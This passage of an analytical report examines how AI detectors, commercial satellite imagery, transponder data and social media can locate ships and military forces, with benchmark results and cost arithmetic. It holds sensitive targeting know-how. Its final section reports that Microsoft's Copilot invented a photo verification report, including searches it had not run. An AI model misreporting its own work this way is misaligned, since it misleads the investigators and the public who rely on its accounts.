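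However, at least the last three detectors in the table had trained on LAE-1M, which includes part of DIOR. Yang and colleagues also tested those three on collections they had not trained on. With text prompts, the detectors scored between 42 and 51 on HRRSD and LEVIR, and between 28 and 32 on AI-TOD, a collection of tiny objects. On VisDrone, which consists of drone pictures, none scored above 5.

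Some of the drop comes from harder pictures and some from naming. In one case, the new collection used the label "boat" where most of the training data used "ship", and the text search confused boats with airliners. Searching with example pictures avoided that mistake. The text search detected helicopters well, but the search by example missed some because the examples were not varied enough.

For a common category in unfamiliar satellite images, a detector's accuracy will therefore probably fall between those of the two groups in the table. Specialised training greatly improves accuracy, but a detector's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another.

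### Finding an aircraft and naming its type

"Airplane" is an easy category because almost all airplanes have wings and a fuselage. Telling one type from another depends on smaller differences, such as wing sweep or the number of engines, which may cover only a few pixels. Military users often need to know the type because transport aircraft and fighters have different uses.

Yang and colleagues tested their detector, RS-MPOD, on four collections with finer categories. MAR20 contains 20 types of military aircraft. MVRSD sorts vehicles into five broad groups, four military and one civilian. FGSD2021 has eight kinds of ship, while SIMD mixes cars, lorries, boats and aircraft. The researchers did not retrain the detector, but gave it either a name for each category, 32 example pictures, or both. The scores are AP50:

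| Collection | Categories | Text | 32 examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR20 | 20 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| MVRSD | 5 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| FGSD2021 | 8 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| SIMD | 15 | 16.4 | 30.6 | 29.2 |

Examples raised scores in every test, but the most striking rise, from 1.0 to 22.0 on MVRSD, is partly due to how badly RS-MPOD handled the dataset's category names. Grounding DINO, trained on the same overhead images, scored 10.4 on MVRSD with text alone, so RS-MPOD's score with examples was about twice the best text-only score. These tests count as zero-shot, but someone still had to find and label 32 examples of each category.

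A detector can find every object and still score low here, because AP counts a perfectly placed box with the wrong type as an error. Suppose a detector located every object, drew no other boxes and guessed the types by listing each object under every category with random confidence. Its precision for each category would be about equal to that category's share of the objects. Those shares add up to 100 per cent, so its mean AP would be about 100 divided by the number of categories. It would score about 5 on MAR20, which has 20 categories, and about 20 on MVRSD, which has five.

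RS-MPOD's text score of 4.6 on MAR20 is close to this guessing level. A detector that found every aircraft but could not tell the types apart would get about this score, but so could one that missed many aircraft and named the rest fairly well. On MVRSD, the text score of 1.0 is so far below the guessing level of 20 that the detector must have missed many vehicles, raised many false alarms or consistently preferred the wrong groups. The score with examples, 22.0, is barely above guessing.

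An organisation with enough labelled images can train a closed-set detector instead of relying on prompts. *SPMR* (2026) describes one built to distinguish fine categories. Its training collections include MAR20, which labels each of its 22,341 aircraft by type, and another that divides 17,573 ships into 50 types. The prompt-based scores therefore indicate what a newcomer can do without assembling such data, and a well-equipped military may be able to recognise more.

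### General-purpose AI models in late 2026

The detectors in these tests might score low simply because they are small compared with the leading general-purpose models. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues compared six of those large models with specialised systems on 34 visual abilities in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026). On ordinary object detection, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 and the specialised detector scored 78.4.

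The result was the opposite for overhead images. At locating an object in a satellite image from a description, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six general models, but with only 26.4. The other five scored between 11.2 and 20.2, and the specialised model scored 75.5. Of all 34 abilities, only microscopy had a wider gap between the best general model and the reference score. Yet the same models were good at answering questions about satellite images, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.0 and the earlier reference model scored 43.9. They could often interpret a scene even when they couldn't draw an accurate box around a small part of it.

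Slightly older models showed the same pattern on military scenes. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 such images. The best recognised the broad type of site in more than 80 per cent of cases, mostly by choosing from a few options, but most models did badly at locating objects. Several scored exactly zero on locating, which may mean that they wrote coordinates in a form the scoring software could not use. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the object descriptions, which may have favoured that model.

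Identifying the exact type of an object also remains difficult. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 30 AI models on drone pictures of ordinary vehicles and asked for each vehicle's make and model. A correct make with the wrong model earned half marks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in the benchmark, but no AI model reached 27 out of 100 on this task, even after combining its answers from several views of the same vehicle. Drone pictures usually show far more detail than satellite pictures, so the task would probably be harder with satellite images.

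Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting in the main test. On a separate task, working out the drone's position relative to a vehicle, its score rose from 57 at that setting to 77 at the highest. More reasoning might also help it name vehicles, although it cannot restore detail missing from the image. These results cover models available up to autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra outscored the other models in both studies, which suggests that scores are still rising.

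*OVEarth-Bench*, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of detectors. It covers 172 categories and uses newly collected images, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training. Without training on the benchmark, the best of 49 models reached an average overlap of 38.75 per cent between its outlines and the correct ones. SAM 3 reached 21.15 per cent, and LAE-DINO, the most accurate detector on DIOR in the table above, reached 17.41 per cent. Models built for satellite images usually did worse than general-purpose ones.

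The benchmark also included prompts for objects that were plausible in a scene but absent. It scored how well models told present objects from absent ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model that drew the most accurate outlines scored 0.14. The highest score was 0.60, from a model whose outlines overlapped the correct ones by only 2.27 per cent on average. A model that outlines objects well may therefore still mark things that are not there.

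### Rare objects and false alarms

Avoiding false alarms matters in a wide search because most of the area is empty. Suppose a coastguard searches 10,000 satellite tiles of open sea for ships, and 20 of the tiles contain one ship each. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the ships and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the empty tiles will mark 18 ships and about 100 empty tiles, so only about 15 per cent of its detections will be ships.

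The general formula is

precision = *r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*))

where *r* is recall, *s* is the share of tiles that contain a ship, and *f* is the share of empty tiles that cause a false alarm. The same detector can look excellent or poor depending on *s*:

| Tiles with a ship, out of 10,000 | Ships found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
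| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

Benchmarks usually resemble the bottom row more than the top one. Nearly two-thirds of Dabaja and Celik's iSAID tiles contained a labelled object, compared with 0.2 per cent of the tiles in the coastguard's search. A detector can therefore be much more precise on a benchmark than in a wide search. On images chosen because they contained objects, 69 per cent of OWLv2's detections were wrong, and that share could be even higher over open sea or desert.

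The coastguard could raise the confidence threshold, but would usually miss more ships as a result. Even if it still found all 18, it would need to cut false alarms from 1 per cent of empty tiles to 0.18 per cent for half of its detections to be correct.

Another option is to keep only the detections that a second detector confirms. If the two were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 16 ships and one false alarm, and precision would rise to 94 per cent. In practice, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both may label a rock surrounded by surf as a ship, for example, especially if they were trained on similar images.

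How much a false alarm matters depends on whether someone checks it. A coastguard analyst can dismiss most of the 100 false alarms by looking at them, so even though 85 per cent of the detections are wrong, the detector still cuts the number of tiles to check from 10,000 to 118. The same precision would be disastrous in a system that acted on each detection without a check.

### Changes of sensor, season and region

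A detector's accuracy can fall when the camera, place or time of year differs from those in its training images. Tsourveloudis found that LLMDet's F1 was 53 per cent on the DIOR collection, where images tend to show a few clear objects, but 12 per cent on FAIR1M, where objects are more numerous and the categories finer. Both figures come from a running score, so the FAIR1M figure also includes the easier images that came earlier and may understate the drop.

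Camera position alone affects accuracy. On Zhou and colleagues' drone pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored about 16 points lower at the highest altitude than at the lowest, averaged over eight tasks. It scored about 12 points lower when the camera pointed straight down, as in many satellite images, than when it was at an angle of 30 degrees. Objects look smaller from higher up, and a steeper view hides their sides.

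Switching from optical images to radar is a much larger change. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models could match an ordinary satellite image to a radar image of the same place, or recognise that none of the options matched. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, was right 73 per cent of the time, while most models built for satellite images scored between 20 and 30 per cent. Matching whole scenes is easier than finding one vehicle among bright radar echoes. A detector trained only on optical images would normally need retraining for radar.

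Blur, haze and noise also cause errors. In a test by Fu and colleagues, most general models correctly answered between 40 and 50 per cent of multiple-choice questions about images with these defects. Results from clean benchmark images are likely to overstate the accuracy military users would get, because they cannot always wait for a clear day.

There is less evidence on how season and region affect accuracy. Neither Tsourveloudis nor Yang and colleagues measured either effect separately. Snow can hide road markings and change the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, while a low winter sun lengthens shadows. Dabaja and Celik suspect that shadows already make SAM 3's boxes less accurate around vehicles and wind turbines. *OVEarth-Bench* has images from six continents, but more from Asia, Europe and North America than from places where good images were harder to obtain. Its average scores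 are therefore less informative about those places, where buildings, vehicles and soil may look different from those in the training images.

A user can check for these problems by labelling a small sample of images from the area and season of interest and measuring the detector's accuracy on it. The sample has to include plenty of empty ground, or the test will miss many false alarms.

### Decoys

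A detector marks objects that resemble the prompt, so it will probably mark a convincing decoy with high confidence. For example, some airports keep a full-size steel mock-up of an aircraft for firefighting practice. A detector that labels the mock-up "airplane" has matched the shape correctly but misidentified the object.

Ordinary false alarms can become rarer as detectors improve, but decoys still limit precision. If an area contains ten real objects and ten decoys that look identical to them in the image, a detector that marks all twenty has a precision of 50 per cent, however good it is at recognising shapes. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because the decoys score as highly as the real objects. Camouflage lowers recall instead, by making real objects resemble their surroundings.

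Telling a dummy from the real thing takes more information than its outline. A finer image, or one that records other wavelengths, may show that the object is made of the wrong material, and a series of images may show that a supposed vehicle never leaves tracks. A skilled deceiver can imitate some of these signs.

Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring how often decoys fool detectors. Neither Tsourveloudis nor Yang and colleagues tested decoys, and people label most datasets by looking at the same kind of image the detector receives. If a decoy fooled the annotator, a detector that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

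## What a search costs in images, computing and analysts' time

The claim that targeting intelligence is getting cheaper covers several costs, which are falling at very different rates. For one search of an area, they add up as follows:

cost = *A* × *p* × *n* + *K* + *F* × *t* × *w*

Here *A* is the area in square kilometres, *p* the price of images per square kilometre and *n* the number of times the buyer photographs the area. *K* is the cost of computing. *F* is the number of alarms the detector raises, *t* the time an analyst needs to check one, and *w* the analyst's wage.

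The coastguard in the previous section searched 10,000 tiles of open sea, and its detector raised 118 alarms. If each tile is 1,000 pixels wide at a ground resolution of 50 cm, the tiles cover 2,500 square kilometres. Suppose the coastguard buys one new image of the whole area at $12 per square kilometre and pays its analysts $40 an hour. The analysts would need about 28 hours to look at every tile for 10 seconds, but only about four hours to check the 118 alarms for two minutes each.

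| Cost | Without a detector | With a detector |
|---|---|---|
| New images, 2,500 km² at $12 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Computing, 10,000 tiles | $0 | $2.50 to $100 |
| Analysts' time at $40 an hour | $1,111 | $157 |
| Total | $31,111 | about $30,200 |

The detector saves 24 hours of work but cuts the total cost by only about 3 per cent, because nearly all the money goes on images. If the coastguard already had the images, the detector would cut the remaining cost by roughly four-fifths. Cheap detection therefore helps most where an organisation has more images than its staff can look at.

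### Image prices since 2000

The table combines price lists published by three resellers. The two rows without a satellite name come from *Pricing* (2025) by SkyFi, a US marketplace for many operators' images. The rows for Vantor and Airbus come from LandInfo (2026), a US reseller. The row for SuperView NEO-1, a Chinese satellite, comes from EOSDA's undated *High Resolution Imagery Price List*.

| Optical image | Archive, per km² | New, per km² | Smallest order of a new image |
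|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m, Airbus | $2.50 | $3.50 | 100 km², $350 |
| 0.51–1 m | $5 | $8 | 25 km², $200 |
| 31–50 cm | $8 | $12 | 25 km², $300 |
| 30 cm, Vantor | $25.50 | $32.50 | 25 km², $813 |
| 30 cm, Airbus | $22.50 | $32.50 | 100 km², $3,250 |
| 30 cm, SuperView NEO-1 | $20 | $25 | 100 km², $2,500 |

Prices were higher when commercial images of this kind first appeared. Space Imaging, a US company, launched the first commercial satellite with 1 m resolution in 1999 and began selling its images on 1 January 2000, according to eoPortal's *Ikonos-2*. About two years later, it cut the price of a new black-and-white image of a place outside North America from $35 to $25 per square kilometre, according to an announcement carried by SpaceNews. The minimum order was 100 square kilometres, which cost $2,500 at the new price. SkyFi's nearest equivalent to that order is in colour and costs $200.

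The price per square kilometre fell by 68 per cent between those two lists, or a little under 5 per cent a year. US consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent over the same period, so the real fall was nearer 7 per cent a year. A single picture also became cheaper because the minimum order shrank, which had a slightly larger effect than the lower price per square kilometre. The price of archive images of North America has fallen much less, from $7 per square kilometre after Space Imaging's cut to $5 now.

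Between July 2023 and 2026, some of the archive image prices listed in LandInfo's *Buying Satellite Imagery* fell slightly, some stayed the same and one kind rose. The minimum order for a new image from the satellites that Vantor now runs fell from 100 square kilometres to 25. Another marketplace, SkyWatch, advertises orders from 0.1 square kilometres in its *Pricing*.

Buying has also become quicker and simpler. Aviation Week's *Space Imaging charging by the square kilometer for one-meter data* reported that Space Imaging promised delivery in as little as three days. Bellingcat, an investigative group, says in a guide for researchers that SkyFi delivers archive images within 24 hours. SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* lists archive images from $15, with no contract or minimum spend. SkyFi now also connects its marketplace to AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

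Radar operators usually charge by the scene, and their prices depend heavily on detail. On SkyFi's price list, a 25 cm radar image of an area 5 by 5 km costs $3,250, or $130 per square kilometre. A new 3 m image of an area 50 by 30 km costs $1,150, or 77 cents per square kilometre. Two of the 3 m images would cover the coastguard's whole area for $2,300, less than a tenth of the price of the optical images. They would show large ships but miss many small boats, and the coastguard would need sharper images to identify the type of ship.

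Subscriptions suit buyers who look at many places often. In 2024, British public bodies could buy a year's viewing access to Planet Labs' images for £150,000, with a limit of 250,000 map tiles a month. That is cheap for near-daily coverage of the world's land, but at a resolution of about 4 m, the images are too coarse to show individual cars.

### Computing

Running a model over the images costs very little. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) lists prices per image of $0.00025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.01 for OpenAI's older GPT-4V. *RAPID* (2026), which describes a system for assessing disaster damage, estimates that each image request to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, costs $0.002 to $0.01. At these prices, submitting each of the coastguard's 10,000 tiles once would cost between $2.50 and $100.

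The coastguard could also use its own hardware. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) describes running a 7-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer that could fly on a satellite. Answering one question about an image of 400 tiles took five to seven minutes. This was too slow and power-hungry for a satellite, according to the paper, which presents software that skips irrelevant tiles. Neither problem would matter much in an office, where processing 10,000 tiles at the same speed would take two to three hours.

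Larger models cost much more to run, sometimes for little benefit. *geo-eval-harness* (2026) compares models by the number of calculations they need to map a million square kilometres, about a tenth of the area of the United States. On one collection of satellite pictures, the most accurate model needed 5.9 times as many calculations as a smaller one and scored 0.9 points higher. *TESSERA v2* (2026) describes models that turn a year of free 10 m images from Europe's Sentinel satellites into numerical summaries that other software can search. Processing the whole world once would take a single Nvidia H100 chip about 100 years with the largest model, or about four months with the smallest. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the largest model would cost $2.2 million to run and the smallest less than $7,000.

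These prices are likely to keep falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the rate may not hold for satellite images, on which the leading general models still draw bounding boxes poorly.

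Even if it did hold, the coastguard would save only about 0.3 per cent of the cost of the search, because a 13-fold fall would cut its computing bill from $100 to about $8. Falling model prices would matter more if software became reliable enough to check the alarms as well, or if somebody wanted to search a whole country's images every day.

### A timed comparison from 2017

The best direct measurement of the labour a detector saves is nine years old. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) timed people at the University of Missouri as they searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence missile sites. The area contained 16.

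Three students first searched by eye. They had about 700 hours' experience with satellite images but none with missile sites, so the researchers gave them an hour's briefing and some example pictures. Each student took 42 to 77 hours (59.9 on average) and found 12 to 15 sites. Their combined F1 score was 90.0 per cent.

The researchers then trained a closed-set network to classify only whether a square of ground contained a missile site. They made about 893,000 training images from 94 examples elsewhere in China by rotating, mirroring and shifting each one and adding black-and-white versions. The network processed 19.7 million overlapping squares and flagged 9,278. Software grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidates, which together covered 0.15 per cent of the area.

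Four people with no experience of satellite images accepted or rejected the candidates one by one. They took 42.3 minutes on average and achieved an F1 score of 89.9 per cent. After allowing for some land the network had skipped, Marcum and colleagues calculated that the assisted search was 81 times faster.

That figure includes only the time people spent looking. The network took about 13 hours to process the images, which reduces the advantage to about fourfold, and preparing and training it took another 23 hours. But a machine can do this work overnight, and a trained network can search the next area without further training. The network did save labour, and people without experience were as accurate as those with some.

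The comparison has other limits. The two groups were made up of different people, and with only 16 sites, each site changes a person's recall by 6 percentage points. One of the four beginners found only 11. All four missed a site that the network had marked with 99.999 per cent confidence, because the grouping software had discarded it as an isolated detection. The sites were also fixed and had a distinctive layout of launch pads, which is why beginners could judge each candidate in a little over a second. Marcum and colleagues note that a single picture often cannot show whether such a site is in use.

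The study also left out the cost of images, the largest in the formula. An image company's foundation gave the researchers access to its archive. At SkyFi's present price of $5 per square kilometre for archive images at about 1 m, images of the area the network searched would cost about $443,000. The 56 hours of labour it saved would be worth about $2,300 at $40 an hour.

### How false alarms reduce the saving

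Fewer than 1% of the Missouri candidates were real sites, but the search was fast because each candidate took so little time to reject. The false-alarm rate matters much more to the coastguard's analysts, who need two minutes for each alarm, perhaps because they compare it with a second image.

| Empty tiles that raise an alarm | Alarms to check | Checking time | Change from 28 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
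| 0.18% | 36 | 1.2 hours | 96% less |
| 1% | 118 | 3.9 hours | 86% less |
| 3% | 317 | 10.6 hours | 62% less |
| 5% | 517 | 17.2 hours | 38% less |
| 10% | 1,016 | 33.9 hours | 22% more |

The saving disappears at 833 alarms, or one for every 12 tiles, because checking an alarm takes 12 times as long as glancing at a tile. An analyst could avoid this by glancing at each alarm for 10 seconds first and spending two minutes only on the doubtful ones. But the analyst may then reject some real ships, in addition to the two of 20 that the detector missed.

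*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* recommends dividing the total cost by the number of correct detections. The coastguard finds 18 ships for about $30,200, or nearly $1,700 per ship. If the same sea contained 200 ships and the detector found 180 of them, the cost would fall to about $170 per ship. Rare objects are expensive to find mainly because the searcher has to buy so many images that contain none.

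### What open-vocabulary models save

Cheaper satellites reduce *p* in the formula. An open-vocabulary detector removes the need to label images and train a model for each new kind of object, work that the formula doesn't include.

*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* puts labelling at 10 to 50 cents a box, so a thousand boxes for one new category would cost $100 to $500. At those rates, labelling the whole DIOR collection would cost about $19,000 to $96,000. The paper also estimates that a system for 100 categories would cost $10,800 for labelling, $316 for training and $500 for a small computer to run it.

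It calculates that this system becomes cheaper than paying Gemini 2.5 Flash $0.00025 per image only after about 55 million images, or some 5,500 searches as large as the coastguard's. At GPT-4V's price of 1 cent an image, the system would pay for itself after little more than a million images. The calculation leaves out accuracy, and detectors trained for a category are usually far more accurate. An extra 1 per cent of false alarms would add more than three hours of checking, worth about $130, to each of the coastguard's searches, so avoiding them could soon justify the cost of labelling.

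So the money saved on each new category is modest, at least for objects that ordinary annotators recognise. Time and flexibility probably matter more, since a user can switch from ferries to fishing boats within minutes, without first collecting examples. For rare objects, collecting examples can be the hardest part. The Missouri team could train on 94 sites because enthusiasts had already compiled a worldwide list. A model that needs only a name or a few pictures removes much of that work, but rare objects often fall into the specialised categories on which such models score worst.

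### Costs that remain high

Watching a place continuously is expensive because the buyer pays for every image. One new 50 cm image of a port costs $300 at SkyFi's prices, so daily images cost about $110,000 a year. According to EOSDA's list, the US company BlackSky's satellites can photograph a place up to 15 times a day at 35 cm, for at least $1,100 per scene of about 25 square kilometres. Buying all 15 images would cost at least $16,500 a day, or about $6 million a year.

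Urgency raises the price further. EOSDA charges $25 per square kilometre for a standard new image from SuperView NEO-1, $50 for a priority order and $88 for an emergency one. LandInfo adds 80 per cent to the price of Vantor's 30 cm images in certain high-demand regions. It also charges an extra $20 per square kilometre for an image with no more than 5 per cent cloud. A crisis can raise demand just when a buyer most needs an image, and sellers or governments may then stop sales altogether.

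Delay also raises the cost of a search when the object is moving. After 15 minutes, the lorry in the earlier example could be anywhere in a circle that would cost about $8,500 to photograph at 50 cm. After 48 minutes, photographing the circle would cost about $87,000, and the lorry would still be moving when the satellite arrived.

Confirming alarms can cost as much as the search. If the coastguard ordered a separate new image for each of its 118 alarms, at the minimum order of $300, it would pay $35,400, more than it paid to photograph the whole area. Analysts can dismiss most alarms using the pictures they already have, but this takes someone who knows what to look for, and that knowledge is still expensive. SkyFi lists ready-labelled collections of aircraft, airbases and naval subjects at $90,000 a year each, many times the cost of the computing in any search described here.

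Kate van Dam, who runs SkyFi's government business, said in an interview for CPM Defence Network's *SkyFi* (2026) that procurement rules, security certification and limits on sharing images are among the things that slow armed forces down. She described the benefits of commercial images as mainly speed, flexibility and resilience, and only partly lower cost. She has an interest in making that argument because her company sells the images, but the prices above support it. Those prices don't include the cost of a weapon that can reach the location in time.

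### Who gains

Detectors help large states mainly by saving analysts' time. These states already own satellites and collect more pictures than people can examine, so another search costs them mainly labour, which a detector sharply reduces. They also buy commercial images to fill gaps. According to a government audit described in Albon (2026), *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data*, the US Space Force bought almost $124 million worth of commercial space data and services from 2023 to 2025. At SkyFi's list price, the whole sum would buy one new 50 cm image of an area about the size of the United States, so even a rich buyer has to choose where to look.

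Smaller states gain more relative to what they had before. A country without satellites could photograph ten 25-square-kilometre sites every day for about $1.1 million a year, which most defence budgets could afford. It can also buy the analysis. *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (Adamowski, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Poland's military had ordered software from a Polish company to analyse radar images automatically. These states still depend on foreign sellers, who can cut them off.

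Companies can spread the cost of an image over many customers. A firm that pays $30,000 for images and sells its findings to 100 subscribers can recover the cost by charging each one $300. Licences limit this. LandInfo's standard price, for example, covers only a single user or internal use, and wider rights cost extra. A company such as MizarVision, which labels other operators' images, must therefore either get them on terms that allow publication or ignore the terms.

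Individuals can now afford to check a known site, but not to search a large area for one. A journalist with $15 to $300 can find out whether a factory has burned down, but could not afford to have a whole province photographed to find it, though free 10 m images might help locate something as large as a factory. Software is a smaller obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on general benchmarks.

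Armed groups face the same prices as individuals, but they also face sellers' checks on customers and need more recent information. Cheap images help them most against fixed places, whose locations were often public already. The images help least against anything that moves, because the groups cannot afford repeated images and usually have few other sensors to fill the gaps. The largest change for them may come from companies that buy images, identify the objects in them and publish the results, which a group can then read for free.

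## Adding ship, flight and phone data to locate forces and individuals

A satellite picture of a tanker at anchor shows the ship's size, shape and position at one moment. It rarely shows the ship's name, and it cannot show whether the crew is waiting for a berth or preparing to pump oil into another ship. The next picture comes hours later. Other sources, many of them free, can supply some of the missing information.

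| Source | What it adds | How recent it is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship transponders | Name, course, speed, stated destination | Seconds or minutes old near a receiver, older far out at sea | Crews switch them off or enter false details |
| Aircraft transponders | Identity, altitude, speed | Seconds old where there are receivers | Crews switch them off |
| Social media posts | What people on the spot saw, sometimes with a position | Minutes to years old | Users repost old pictures or share fakes |
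| Public records | Owner, size, history | Often months old | Owners register false details |
| Commercial location data | Where phones have been, and their owners' routines | Almost live to months old | Owners block tracking, and apps supply wrong positions |

International rules require most large merchant ships to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). According to Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a daily bulletin from a maritime data company, the signal gives the ship's identity, dimensions, position, course, speed and voyage details. These details help analysts match a signal to a ship in a satellite image. If a ferry was doing 30 km/h when it sent its last signal, ten minutes before the image was taken, it should appear 5 km further along its course. The rules exempt warships, so AIS reveals much more about merchant shipping than about navies. Flight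 data has a similar gap because military aircraft can switch off their transponders.

A social media post can reveal a ship's location when the ship is not transmitting. In March 2026, a French naval officer ran about 7 km on the deck of an aircraft carrier or one of its escorts and logged the run on Strava, a fitness app. The newspaper Le Monde used the record to find the carrier group and confirmed the location with a satellite photo, according to The Maritime Executive's *Fitness App Reveals Location of French Carrier Strike Group*. The deployment was already public. De Ruiter (2026), writing for Euronews, noted that the group had been in the eastern Mediterranean since 9 March.

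The app gave an exact position, which makes a satellite search much cheaper. At SkyFi's prices, new 50 cm images of 100,000 square kilometres of sea would cost $1.2 million, while the minimum order around a known point costs $300. But Le Monde published its story six days after the officer's run on 13 March. A ship travelling at 30 km/h can cover more than 4,000 km in that time, so the published position was of little use for finding the group again.

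### Switched-off and falsified signals

Transponder data can quickly become unreliable, as it did in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. In September, *Hormuz shipping mystery* (Hilotin, 2026) reported that Saudi oil loadings had risen sevenfold while visible ship traffic collapsed because tankers were switching off their AIS transponders. Crews had good reason to do this, as the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats, warned that month that Iranian forces were putting particular pressure on ships with AIS switched on (JMIC, 2026).

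The same advisory put traffic through the strait in single digits based on independent tracking data, and at about 30 ships a day based on US Navy figures. The two figures count different ships, so the gap between them doesn't show how many had stopped broadcasting their positions. The navy counted only ships that crossed with US help, while the tracking figure covered other cargo ships and left out small vessels and those calling at nearby Iranian ports.

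Switching off a ship's AIS transponder hides its name from the public. Radar and satellites can still detect the ship, as Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, a ship captain's analysis. Satellite images are therefore most useful for ships that AIS misses, though someone then has to identify them.

False signals can also show a ship that does not exist. On 22 November, a very large Iranian tanker called Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on ship-tracking sites, and by the next day its signals placed it beyond the US naval blockade. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), analysts doubted the ship was real because it had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps throughout its working life, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other tracking services also did not list it. FleetLeaks'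 *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) adds that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements.

An honest crew can transmit a false position too, because AIS normally takes its position from satellite navigation. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills*, reported in November that jamming was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait.

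### How much a second source adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. In odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The coastguard in the earlier example had 118 alarms, 18 of them ships and 100 false, so the odds that any one alarm was a ship were 18 to 100, a probability of about 15 per cent. Suppose the coastguard checks each alarm against AIS. It finds a matching signal for 60 per cent of the real ships and for 3 per cent of the false alarms, where another ship was passing. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 3 = 20, and the new odds are 360 to 100. An alarm with a matching signal therefore has a 78 per cent chance of being a ship.

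Counting the alarms gives the same answer. On average, 10.8 of the 18 ships and 3 of the 100 false alarms have a matching signal, so ships make up 10.8 of the 13.8 alarms with a match, or 78 per cent.

The check against AIS leaves 7.2 ships without a signal and 97 false alarms. Each remaining detection has a 7 per cent chance of being a ship, so the coastguard cannot just discard them. If it is looking for illegal fishing, the ships without a signal may be the ones it wants, since it could have found the others from AIS without buying images.

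The likelihood ratio also depends on how people behave. If so many crews switched off their transponders that only 10 per cent of real ships had a matching signal, the ratio would fall to 3.3 and a match would raise the probability to only 38 per cent. Deliberately false signals would lower the ratio further.

### Why copies add nothing

Suppose a blog also reports a ship at the same place. If the blogger saw the ship from the shore, and this evidence also has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds rise from 3.6 to 72 and the probability from 78 to 98.6 per cent. But if the blogger copied the report from an AIS map, the report would appear whether or not the ship was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 78 per cent.

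Partial copying weakens the evidence almost as much. Suppose the blogger copies the map half the time and otherwise looks at the sea, reporting 60 per cent of real ships and 3 per cent of false alarms. Once AIS has shown a ship, the blogger will also report it 80 per cent of the time if it is real and 51.5 per cent of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6 instead of 20, and the probability that the ship is real rises only to 85 per cent.

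The same problem arises when several tracking sites show the same ship, because they may all be repeating one radio signal. Checks against a shipping register and a satellite image exposed the fake tanker because neither depends on that signal. Anyone who combines sources therefore has to find out where each one got its information, which can take longer than collecting the sources.

### What language-model agents add

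A language-model agent is a model that can use tools such as web search and choose its next step based on the results. In open-source work, it can collect and translate pages, match names and times, and summarise what it finds. A coastguard's agent could read harbour notices in several languages, match two spellings of the same fishing boat's name and compare the boat's landing times with the satellite pictures. Like a detector, the agent saves analysts time, but the coastguard still has to check the result.

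*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collection and analysis but little on verification. More than 20 of the studies raised invented findings as a concern, yet only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced them. It found a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. The field also has no shared benchmark, which makes systems hard to compare.

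Tests of particular skills have had more worrying results. For *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked for the place, date and photographer of each. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. One model said a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco had been damaged by the shelling of a Ukrainian city, apparently because the same description fitted photographs of both. Microsoft's Copilot invented a verification report, including searches it had not run, and concluded that a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar showed a cathedral in Moscow.

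That test was hard because it required the photographer's name, and newer models have since replaced all seven. OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest one tested, did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. An investigator may need only the place, which the chatbots got right more often than the date or photographer.

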